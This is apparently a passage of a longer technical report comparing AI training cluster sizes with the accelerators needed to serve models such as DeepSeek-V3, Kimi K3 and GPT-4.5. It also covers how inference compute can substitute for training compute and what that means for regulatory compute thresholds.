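The largest public speed tests used far fewer chips than these sites. In MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, companies time their systems on set training tasks. Hardwareluxx reports that the largest Nvidia system in the latest round had 10,240 GB300s and Google's largest entry had 8,192 TPUs. Each is roughly a tenth of the number OpenAI gives for Astra. Companies have little reason to tie up 100,000 chips for a benchmark, so the entries don't cast doubt on OpenAI's claim, but no outsider has measured how well a cluster of that size performs.

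Counting all of a site's accelerators as if one training run used them can badly distort the comparison with serving. If a serving replica needs 100 accelerators, Colossus 2 has 5,500 times as many, but that ratio applies to a training run only if the run uses the entire site.

### Whether frontier training still needs giant clusters

In May 2026, Lockwood argued in a short talk that developers no longer need giant clusters to train better models. He wrote the talk in 90 minutes and called it partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly editorial. He has first-hand experience of a giant cluster, but he also has a commercial interest in how customers build theirs, because he had moved from Microsoft to VAST, which sells data-storage systems for AI.

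Lockwood's main evidence is the contrast between two OpenAI models. Microsoft built a huge cluster for the successor to GPT-4, and OpenAI used all of it to train a model that Lockwood doesn't name but is clearly GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's mainstream model at the time, and OpenAI shut it down after five months. A few months before GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it was received much more warmly.

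Lockwood thinks that OpenAI trained the reasoning model on an older, smaller cluster. The two models appeared so close together that they probably didn't share a cluster, and Microsoft hadn't mentioned a second giant one. His guess is plausible, but OpenAI has said little about the hardware. Even if he is right, one disappointing model is weak evidence that larger runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, since GPT-4.5 could have fallen short for reasons other than its size.

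Lockwood also describes developers using large clusters to shorten training runs. A job that takes 10,000 GPUs a month would take 100,000 GPUs about three days. The total GPU time is the same, but engineers don't have to watch the run around the clock for weeks, and they find out sooner if the model is going wrong. His data on a couple of dozen production runs suggested that developers now prefer to train moderately sized models for hours or days. He doesn't identify the developers, so it is unclear whether the sample includes any frontier models.

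The three-day figure holds only if ten times as many GPUs do ten times as much useful work, and in practice there is a limit to this scaling. Developers usually speed up training by adding groups of accelerators and splitting the training text among them. With ten times as many groups, each update to the model covers ten times as much text unless every group takes a smaller portion. When updates cover very large amounts of text, the model learns less from the same total amount. When the portions are very small, the accelerators spend time waiting for data to cross the network.

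Microsoft's experience suggests that moderate increases in cluster size are manageable. When the company went from 4,096 to 8,192 GPUs, utilisation fell from 22% to 16%, and tuning brought it back to 20%. Microsoft changed the model's design at the same time, so the larger cluster was not the only cause of the drop. This doubling is also limited evidence about a tenfold increase to 100,000 GPUs.

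A giant cluster finishes a training run sooner, but whether a developer needs one depends on how much compute the run takes. Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 8,192 GB200s in three weeks. At 20% utilisation, 100,000 GB200s could repeat that in about a day and a half. Microsoft's 8,192 GPUs would need about 340 days for the invented model, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Few developers would wait that long, particularly when the chips lose value so quickly. Lockwood cites an analysis estimating that the value of a GPU's computing time falls by 70–80% in two years.

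MAI-Thinking-1 is good evidence for a limited version of Lockwood's argument. Microsoft AI reports that the model is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. A cluster of about 8,000 recent GPUs can therefore produce a strong medium-sized model, at least by its developer's own tests. This does not show that a cluster of that size could produce the best model available.

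OpenAI's decisions since the talk are evidence against the broader version. Four months later, it released Astra, the product of its largest run to date, and claimed leading results on several benchmarks. Huang promised in his post that another 400,000 GPUs would come online next. OpenAI would be unlikely to have gone on to a larger run if it had concluded from GPT-4.5 that very large runs were a mistake.

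Lockwood argues that companies committed to their building plans before they learned better. Microsoft bought its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2023, when GPT-4 had just made scaling up look like the way forward. That may explain Fairwater, but it doesn't explain newer projects well. According to CalcSnippets, OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had added more than 3 gigawatts of planned capacity in the previous 90 days. But a company could want that much capacity for serving and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so the new commitments don't prove that it needs a larger training cluster.

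Reinforcement learning is another reason Lockwood could be partly right. If most accelerators end up generating rollouts, as they did in Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job, training a frontier model could take more compute than ever without a larger single cluster.

Astra would be a better test if OpenAI published how long it took. At Microsoft's utilisation, 100,000 GB200s would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, a third of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. A run of that size would fit Lockwood's account, because a cluster a tenth as large could finish it in a month. In 90 days, the 100,000 GB200s would perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the smaller cluster two and a half years.

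## How many accelerators one running model needs

Companies that keep their models' weights private rarely disclose how many accelerators one replica uses. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide better evidence because the people who host them publish working set-ups. For one such model, DeepSeek has disclosed the sizes of the training cluster, the replicas and the whole serving fleet, so both ratios can be calculated from real figures.

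### DeepSeek's cluster, replicas and fleet

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on the full cluster. V3 has 671 billion parameters, and so does R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same design.

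DeepSeek divides serving between two groups of GPUs. The first group processes each prompt and builds its KV cache, then sends the cache over the network to the second group, which generates the answer. Engineers can tune the first group for arithmetic and the second for memory. The split also stops long new prompts from interrupting answers already in progress. A complete replica contains at least one group of each kind.

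A prompt-reading unit has 32 GPUs. In the design that DeepSeek described in December 2024, a writing unit had 320 GPUs, and each held one expert from each layer. By February 2025 the company was using 144 GPUs per writing unit, each holding two of the experts that the router chooses among and one that every token uses. The February figures come from DeepSeek's account of its own service, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. The smallest complete replica in the February design had one unit of each kind, or 176 GPUs, which gives a cluster-to-replica ratio of about 12.

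The invented model had a ratio of about a thousand. DeepSeek trained on a seventh as much text and took longer, so it needed a much smaller cluster. It also built replicas about ten times larger than needed to fit the model in memory, because large replicas produce cheaper tokens.

DeepSeek reported that V3 and R1 together occupied an average of 226.75 machines, and 278 at the peak, over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. Each machine had eight GPUs, so the two models used 1,814 GPUs on average and 2,224 at the peak, about as many as DeepSeek had used to train V3. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* gives the same machine counts.

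The token counts show how DeepSeek divided its machines between reading input and writing output. Users sent 608 billion tokens that day, and the models generated 168 billion. Each reading machine processed about 73,700 tokens a second, including input already cached, and each writing machine produced about 14,800. The service therefore needed about 95 machines for reading and 131 for writing, which together match the reported total. On average, more than three reading units worked alongside each writing unit. A writing unit and its share of the reading units used about 250 GPUs.

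| DeepSeek's serving GPUs | Number | Training cluster of 2,048 divided by this number |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reading unit and one writing unit, February 2025 | 176 | 12 |
| One writing unit with its average share of reading GPUs | About 250 | 8 |
| One reading unit and one writing unit, December 2024 design | 352 | 6 |
| Whole fleet, average | 1,814 | 1.1 |
| Whole fleet, peak | 2,224 | 0.9 |

DeepSeek did not say how much of the fleet served V3 and how much served R1. It also shifted machines from serving to research and training at night, when demand fell.

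At its average size, the fleet used about 43,500 GPU-hours a day. At that rate, serving would use as much GPU time in 64 days as V3's entire training, which took 2.79 million GPU-hours. The training total excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments and the extra training for R1.

### The smallest set-up and the economical one

V3 can run on far fewer GPUs than DeepSeek uses. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 671 gigabytes, which is slightly too much for eight 80-gigabyte GPUs but fits easily on 16. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a recipe for a popular open-source serving program, uses eight H200s, which have more memory than H100s. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model, runs on four GB300s at one byte per parameter or on two at half a byte, according to vLLM (2026).

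A single user needs even less. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a server with one consumer GPU, costing about $10,000, that runs the complete V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. DeepSeek's own users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, but the company could serve many more people at that speed. Each machine generating answers had about 700 in progress at once, so a 144-GPU unit had nearly 13,000.

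Operators build large replicas because each machine in them can produce more tokens. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the open-source AI research group LMSYS, compares V3 running on pairs of machines, with 16 H100s per replica, to V3 running on a writing unit of nine machines, with 72 H100s. Each machine in the large unit produced about 22,300 tokens a second, 5.2 times as many as a machine in a pair.

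The gain came largely from memory. In a 16-GPU replica, each GPU holds a sixteenth of the model, which leaves little room for users' caches. Spreading the experts over 72 GPUs freed enough memory for batches four times as large. The 72-GPU unit also had better software, including separate reading and writing, so its size doesn't account for the whole improvement.

Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also finds that output per machine rises as more machines share the experts. The gain is limited because some experts are used more often than others. As more machines are added, the work is divided less evenly, and every GPU has to wait for the busiest one. DeepSeek reduces the problem by keeping extra copies of the most used experts and rearranging them as demand changes.

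An operator can aim to use fewer GPUs or to lower the cost per token, and the two aims lead to replicas of very different sizes. A large replica costs less per token only if enough people use it.

### Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. With one-byte weights and long prompts, it needs at least 16 H800s or H200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*. Later versions are about the same size but have half-byte weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives a minimum of eight H200s, and vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists a working set-up with four B300s, a newer Nvidia chip.

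A small replica can still give good service. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* describes a four-B200 setup that gives each user about 50 tokens a second, more than twice the speed of DeepSeek's service in 2025.

Engineers used far more accelerators to produce output cheaply on older chips. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a replica with 128 H200s, 32 for reading prompts and 96 for writing output. The writing GPUs produced 288,000 tokens a second at a reported cost of 21 cents per million tokens.

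That cost covers only the 96 writing GPUs, at the stated rental price of $2.30 an hour. Including all 128 GPUs raises it from 21 cents to 28. The two groups also couldn't both have worked at full speed on the test requests, which had 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output. The reading group could process about 112 such requests a second, enough for only about 11,000 output tokens a second. The 288,000 figure is therefore the writing group's capacity, and a real service with that mix would need many more reading GPUs to reach that rate.

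LMSYS also seems to have sacrificed speed to keep the cost low. It reports a writing batch of 480. If that means 480 answers per GPU, as the output suggests, each user received only about six tokens a second.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released as an open model in July 2026, is much larger. It has about 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, according to Lambda, a cloud company that hosts it. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes at roughly half a byte each. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) notes that the model barely fits on eight B300s and needs at least 16 B200s or GB200s. Eight GB200s have about 1.49 terabytes of memory in total, slightly less than the weights alone need.

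Companies have also run K3 on other chips. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* gives a recipe for 32 H200s, and Hyperstack (2026) started the model on 32 H100s, which it rents for $64 an hour in total. AMD used eight of its own MI355X chips and said it aimed to get the model running rather than reach peak performance.

The earlier memory rule, which allows as much room for the cache as for the weights, fits these minimums fairly well. For K3, it gives 11 GB300s, 17 GB200s or 39 H100s, compared with working set-ups of 8, 16 and 32. K3 needs less cache than most models because about three-quarters of its layers store a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a growing record.

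Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators connected by very fast links, according to Northflank (2026). The recommendation is for serving the model efficiently, since it also runs on eight.

### What rack-scale hardware changes

Nvidia's standard H100 machines have fast links among only eight GPUs, so a replica that needs more than eight depends partly on the slower network between machines. A newer 72-GPU rack can hold a large replica with fast links among all its GPUs.

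Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, calculated what this could do for V3's speed. They supposed that each GPU holds one expert and that 32 tokens from each GPU go out to the experts at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, as about 7,000 numbers. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back:

> data to exchange in each layer = 32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes ≈ 6 megabytes

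A typical network between machines carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes about 121 microseconds. DeepSeek alternates between two batches, which doubles the time per layer, and its V3 model has 61 layers. A token therefore takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens a second. By the same calculation, a rack with links of 900 gigabytes a second would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens a second.

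The calculation leaves out most delays, so neither limit is a forecast of real speed. Zhao and colleagues had not tested the figure for the rack. DeepSeek's service reached about a third of the lower limit.

The best measured speeds for K3 fall between the two limits, though K3 is a different and larger model. On 16 GB300s, vLLM generated 118 tokens a second for a single user. Speculative decoding raised this to 370. It works better on predictable text, yielding about 4.7 accepted tokens per step for programming and 2.6 for creative writing.

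Newer racks also allow smaller replicas. CoreWeave, another cloud company, needs at least eight GB300s to run one replica of K3 and can fit nine replicas in one rack. An operator who wants cheaper tokens can instead spread one replica over most of the rack, as Moonshot AI recommends.

The choice still trades speed against total output. Splitting each calculation among a few GPUs gives every user fast answers but leaves room for few users. More users fit when the experts are spread over many GPUs, but traffic between the GPUs slows each answer. vLLM has also tested an intermediate arrangement for K3, with eight GPUs for reading prompts and 16 for writing answers.

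Rack-scale hardware has reduced the minimum number of GPUs for a model of V3's size from 16 to two or four. It has probably reduced the economical number much less, because serving requests in large batches is still cheaper. LMSYS used 72 H100s in nine machines for the part of its V3 deployment that generates output. An operator could now put the same number of GPUs in one rack and avoid the slower network between machines.

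### Estimating GPT-4.5's replica from its price

OpenAI has not disclosed how many GPUs a replica of GPT-4.5 used. Lockwood estimates about 120. He assumes that GPT-4o ran on a single machine with eight H100s, which offers the most memory available without using the slower network between machines. He then multiplies eight by 15 because GPT-4.5's price was 15 times GPT-4o's. He also assumes that OpenAI's profit margin was no higher on GPT-4.5 than on GPT-4o.

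The calculation needs a further assumption, because price per token depends on how much GPU time each token takes. A replica with twice as many GPUs costs no more per token if it also produces twice as many tokens. The full relationship is:

> GPUs for GPT-4.5 = GPUs for GPT-4o × 15 × relative output ÷ relative markup

Relative output is the total number of tokens per second that a GPT-4.5 replica produces, divided by the total for a GPT-4o replica. Relative markup compares the two models' ratios of price to cost. Lockwood's answer is correct only if both equal 1.

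DeepSeek's prices give a reason to doubt that markups are equal. The company charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 in early 2025, while LMSYS's costs imply that V3 sold for about $1. R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters and ran on the same type of GPU, so most of the price difference probably came from markup. R1's longer answers, which need more cache, may explain some of it.

DeepSeek also had a lot of room to vary its prices. It calculated that selling all its tokens at R1's rates would have earned $562,027 a day, more than six times the rental value of the GPUs. Actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper and many users paid nothing. OpenAI could have set a high markup on GPT-4.5 to limit demand, or a low one to attract users. Lockwood's method gives 60 GPUs if the markup was twice GPT-4o's, and 240 if it was half GPT-4o's.

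The assumption that both models run at the same speed is also doubtful, since a larger model usually takes longer to generate each token. If GPT-4.5 generated tokens at half GPT-4o's speed for the same number of users, the estimate would fall from 120 to 60.

Batch size could change the estimate in either direction. An expensive model may attract too few users to fill its batches, which raises the cost of each token without requiring more GPUs. But a replica with 120 GPUs has far more memory than one with eight, so it could handle larger batches in a busy service. If its total output were twice GPT-4o's, the estimate would rise to 240 GPUs.

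The figure of eight GPUs for GPT-4o is also a guess. Fitting a model into one machine keeps the system simple, but DeepSeek used 176 GPUs for a model that fits on 16. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that OpenAI and other leading developers now use separate units for reading and writing, and spread a model's experts over many GPUs. If OpenAI already served GPT-4o that way, the size of its replicas depended on efficiency as well as memory, and multiplying that size by a price ratio would have little meaning.

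Open models provide a rough test of the same method. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, according to Northflank, nearly seven times what R1 cost in early 2025. A DeepSeek model of R1's size fits on two GB300s, so the method predicts about 14 for K3. That is reasonably close to the actual minimum of eight, but the two companies set their prices more than a year apart, so the result is weak evidence of the method's usual accuracy.

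The price estimate alone is consistent with a GPT-4.5 replica needing either 60 or 240 H100s, but memory bandwidth provides a separate check. Dylan Patel estimated that GPT-4 would need about 60 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth to give 64 users 30 tokens a second each. That would take about 18 H100s at full bandwidth, or about 60 at 30% of it, the share reached in Epoch AI's benchmark data. A model with twice as many parameters would need between 36 and 120. The size of GPT-4.5 is unknown, but around a hundred H100s per replica is plausible.

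### Which replicas come close to a hundred

The table includes minimum set-ups as well as those that engineers designed for speed or cheap output.

| Model | Accelerators in one replica | Chip | Type of set-up | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2 or 4 | GB300 | Small, depending on precision | vLLM |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | H200 | Default recipe | vLLM |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | H100 | Baseline in a test | LMSYS |
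| DeepSeek-V3 | 104 (32 + 72) | H100 | Cheap output, with the units tested separately | LMSYS |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 176 (32 + 144) | H800 | Public service | Atlas Cloud |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 352 (32 + 320) | H800 | Earlier design for public service | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K2 | 16 | H800 or H200 | Minimum at one byte per weight | vLLM |
| Kimi K2 | 128 (32 + 96) | H200 | Cheap output in a benchmark | LMSYS |
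| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | B200 | About 50 tokens a second per user | NVIDIA |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | GB300 | Minimum | CoreWeave |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | GB200 | Working recipe | NVIDIA |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | H100 | Working set-up on older chips | Hyperstack |
| Kimi K3 | 64 or more | Not specified | Developer's recommendation | Northflank |
| GPT-4.5 | About 120 | H100 | Inferred from price | Lockwood |

The two LMSYS tests and DeepSeek's public service are the best evidence for the figure of about a hundred accelerators. All three used H100s or closely related chips and needed thousands of simultaneous requests to be economical. Moonshot AI's recommendation for K3 is consistent with the hundred-accelerator figure, but Lockwood's estimate is too uncertain to add much.

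A hundred accelerators is too high an estimate for a company that only wants to serve a model to a small group. K3, the largest open model in the table, runs on eight to 32 accelerators, depending on the chip. A closed frontier model might be several times larger and need proportionally more, but its developer could still start with the minimum number and accept a higher cost per token.

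## Experiments on moving compute between training and use

The gap between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to answer a question is partly a design choice. A developer can widen it by training a smaller model for longer, or narrow it by training less and letting the model reason at length or attempt each problem many times.

### Training smaller models for longer

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the compute for serving to the calculation behind the Chinchilla guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter:

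> total compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

They then looked for the model size and amount of training text that need the least total compute at a fixed quality, measured by how well the model predicts text. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla model with 30 billion parameters and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. A model with 13.6 billion parameters, trained on 2.84 times as much text, would need 28% less compute in total.

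The smaller model takes about 29% more compute to train and 55% less to process each token. Training it in the same time would require a cluster 29% larger, but its weights would fill fewer than half as many accelerators. The ratio of training compute to compute per token is 2.84 times as high. The ratio of the training cluster's size to that of a serving replica rises by the same factor if memory determines how many accelerators the replica needs.

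FLOP counts understate the advantage because accelerators use little of their arithmetic capacity when generating text. With 2 trillion tokens of demand, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model uses only 1.3% more FLOP than the most compute-efficient model of the same quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one. The cost estimate assumes 1% utilisation when generating text, a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, so a busy service would probably save less.

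The calculation works only if small models keep improving when developers train them on far more text than usual. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Quality kept improving across the range they tested, but they trained only the smallest size on 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000.

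The benefit of extra text also shrank in the long runs, and it was smaller than predicted by formulas fitted to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter. The savings estimated above rely on a formula of that kind, so they may be too high.

Developers have also shifted toward training models on more text for their size. Meta trained its first 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 1 trillion tokens, or about 140 per parameter. Two generations later, it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion, or about 1,900 per parameter. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that across many published models, parameter counts have halved about every 15 months relative to the Chinchilla recommendation. This shift has a limit, according to a finding cited in the same paper. Below a certain size, a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks from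 any amount of text, because common tasks use up its capacity.

### Spending more on each answer

If the hypothetical model reasons for 500,000 tokens before it writes a 500-token reply, the answer takes about a thousand times as much compute as the reply alone, even without counting attention. The training run then takes as much compute as 600 million answers instead of 600 billion. The training cluster and the minimum replica stay the same size, but the company needs a much larger fleet to answer the same number of questions.

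Reasoning at that length would also keep the user waiting more than six hours at 22 tokens a second. Separate attempts at the same problem can run in parallel, so they can use a lot of compute without a long wait.

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far developers could trade training compute for inference compute with each of several techniques. They gave the results in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and stopped counting where the marginal exchange rate became worse than six to one.

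| Technique | Where the evidence came from | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Smaller model, more training text | Language models | 1.2 orders (16×) | 0.7 orders (5×) |
| Pruning, which removes unimportant weights | Image models | About 1 order (10×) | About 1 order (10×) |
| Tree search, which explores many possible moves | The board game Hex | 1.6 orders (40×) | 1.6 orders (40×) |
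| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | Programming problems | 3 orders (1,000×) | 6 orders (1,000,000×) |
| Repeated attempts, answers costly to check | Programming problems | 1 order (10×) | 1.45 orders (28×) |
| Chain of thought, or written-out reasoning | No suitable data | No estimate | No estimate |

The row for easily checked answers implies that a developer could use a thousandth of the training compute and make up for it with a million times the inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in that figure. They had extended a curve over twice the range of their data, and on a set of mathematics problems the gains from repeated attempts eventually stopped. They also expected combinations of techniques to save less than the separate figures imply, typically two or three orders of magnitude in all.

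A newer paper, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026), combined repeated attempts with longer training. It compared 106 saved models of different sizes, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Each model got the same inference budget, so smaller models got more attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model solved 49.9% of the problems. With the same training compute, the best model trained near the Chinchilla ratio had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3%. The budgets work out to about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 attempts per problem for the small model, and about 21 tokens per parameter and two attempts for the large one.

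The small, long-trained models scored higher than the comparison models on all eight tasks, but some scores were close to zero, such as 1.4% against 0.3% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Results from models this small are weak evidence about frontier models, but they do suggest that a developer who plans to use many attempts per question has a further reason to train a small model for longer. Each attempt then uses a tiny amount of compute relative to the training run, although the total for all the attempts at a question is not tiny.

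### Measurements on reasoning models

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much extra inference helps frontier models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five difficult benchmarks. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

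They let each model use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt at a task, including the text it read, and submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except for the HealthBench token budget, where gains are in the benchmark's own points.

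| Benchmark | Usual and tested token budgets | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, without feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
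| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The gains from larger budgets varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The two programming benchmarks show little gain partly because the tested budgets were less than twice the usual ones, which were already large. HealthBench is a clearer negative result because using hundreds of times more tokens added almost nothing to scores.

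Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models in the main test, levelled off earlier than their successors. Tests with a small budget can therefore understate the difference between old and new models. In separate tests on hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

### Where the exchange stops

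Repeated attempts help only when someone can recognise the right answer. If each attempt has the same independent probability of success, p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

> chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. A programmer with a reliable automatic test can find the program that works, but someone who asks for business advice 500 times may get one excellent answer and have no way to identify it. Picking an answer at random leaves the chance of success at 1%. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, the chance per attempt is zero and more attempts don't help.

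In the AI Security Institute's tests without feedback, a model got credit for any correct submission, even if it later submitted something else. This scoring is more lenient than ordinary use. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Depending on the benchmark and the feedback, 3 to 14 submissions were enough to get 90% of the benefit from resubmitting.

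The gains from longer reasoning also level off. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) covers 19 open models, whose accuracy rose with compute per answer up to a point that depended on the task. On easier mathematics tests, the models reached that point below 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is enough for the invented model to write 25,000 tokens. They needed considerably more for competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Beyond some level of difficulty, extra compute could not make up for a model's lack of ability.

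Reasoning for too long can even make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks individual problems and finds that models sometimes abandon correct answers as they keep reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), longer reasoning lowered accuracy on tasks built to provoke such failures, but not on standard arithmetic tests. The problem may therefore be uncommon in everyday use, but a company can't assume that doubling the compute for an answer will improve it.

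### Inference in deployment and inference in training

Toby Ord's report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) treats extra inference during deployment separately from extra inference during training, because the two affect the industry and regulation differently.

Two customers can send the same question to the same replica and get answers of different quality if one pays for a short reply and the other pays for long reasoning and several attempts. The company can offer both with one model, since the more expensive answer just uses more accelerator time. Extra training, by contrast, improves the model for everyone who uses it.

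Extra inference adds to the cost of every request, as *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, so a company has good reason to charge more for it. Ord pointed out in October 2025 that OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference.

How much a customer gains by paying for more compute depends on the task. Ord suggests that a difficult mathematics problem might justify a thousand times as much compute as a simple request. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that a larger token budget helps much more with mathematics than with medical questions.

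Extra inference during training can improve the model for every later user without increasing the compute needed for each answer. Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search program called the network thousands of times to look further ahead. The network played better with search than alone. After every 25,000 games, the engineers trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, then repeated the process with the improved network.

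After training for 40 days on 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players, who were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, roughly professional level. Training had built much of the benefit of search into the network.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, as Microsoft did with the specialists behind MAI-Thinking-1. Repeating the cycle of search and distillation many times, as in AlphaGo Zero, might let a language model improve quickly, possibly out of public view. Ord had not seen a company do this successfully with language models, and he warned that progress might soon level off. If the method worked, it would shift compute from answering queries back into training and widen the gap again.

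### The dispute over training-compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to determine which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord worries that a developer could train a model with only 10²⁴ FLOP, then use 10,000 times as much inference to match a model trained with 10²⁷.

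Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators take inference into account. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually replaces about 100 times the training compute. For mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times the inference compute replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. Ord's example, in which 10,000 times the inference compute replaces 1,000 times the training compute, assumes a larger reduction in training compute than their general estimate, and less inference compute than their estimate for mathematics and programming.

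Ruiloba Portilla wrote his reply to Ord as a fellow of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though the reply may not represent the institute's view. The team has a stake in the question because it has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²².

Ruiloba Portilla grouped public test results by the models' training compute and the number of tokens they generated. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in inference compute may be even smaller, because models with less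 training compute are often smaller and use fewer FLOP per token.

If that rate held for three steps in a row, about 3,000 times the tokens would replace 1,000 times the training compute, an even better exchange than Ord supposed. So the disagreement is about how far inference can replace training compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off as tokens increase in every period he examined, and that models with more training compute do better at any given number of tokens. He concludes that extra inference can lift a model somewhat above its training class, but is unlikely to make it match a model trained with 1,000 times the compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues from theory that inference should run into similar diminishing returns if it substitutes for training as Villalobos and Atkinson proposed.

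A comparison of two open OpenAI models supports his view. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher on every test. On scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, though on some easier tests the smaller model gained at least as much. On the hard tasks that matter most to regulators, extra reasoning therefore seems to be a poor substitute for training.

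Most of his other data come from models that differ in age, maker and training method, so training compute may not explain all the differences between them. The training figures for closed models are estimates. He also leaves out repeated attempts with a selection step, the technique with the largest range in Villalobos and Atkinson's table.

That omission matters for hacking because an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked. Someone who wants one successful attack can also spend far more on it than a company could on each ordinary request. The AI Security Institute's hacking results were still rising at 50 million tokens, so this part of Ord's concern remains.

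Ruiloba Portilla gives more weight to the use of inference during training. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, although his estimates vary widely with the method. It is therefore rapidly becoming cheaper for companies to produce good reasoning for other models to learn from. He has no direct evidence that any company is repeating the full cycle of improvement and distillation.

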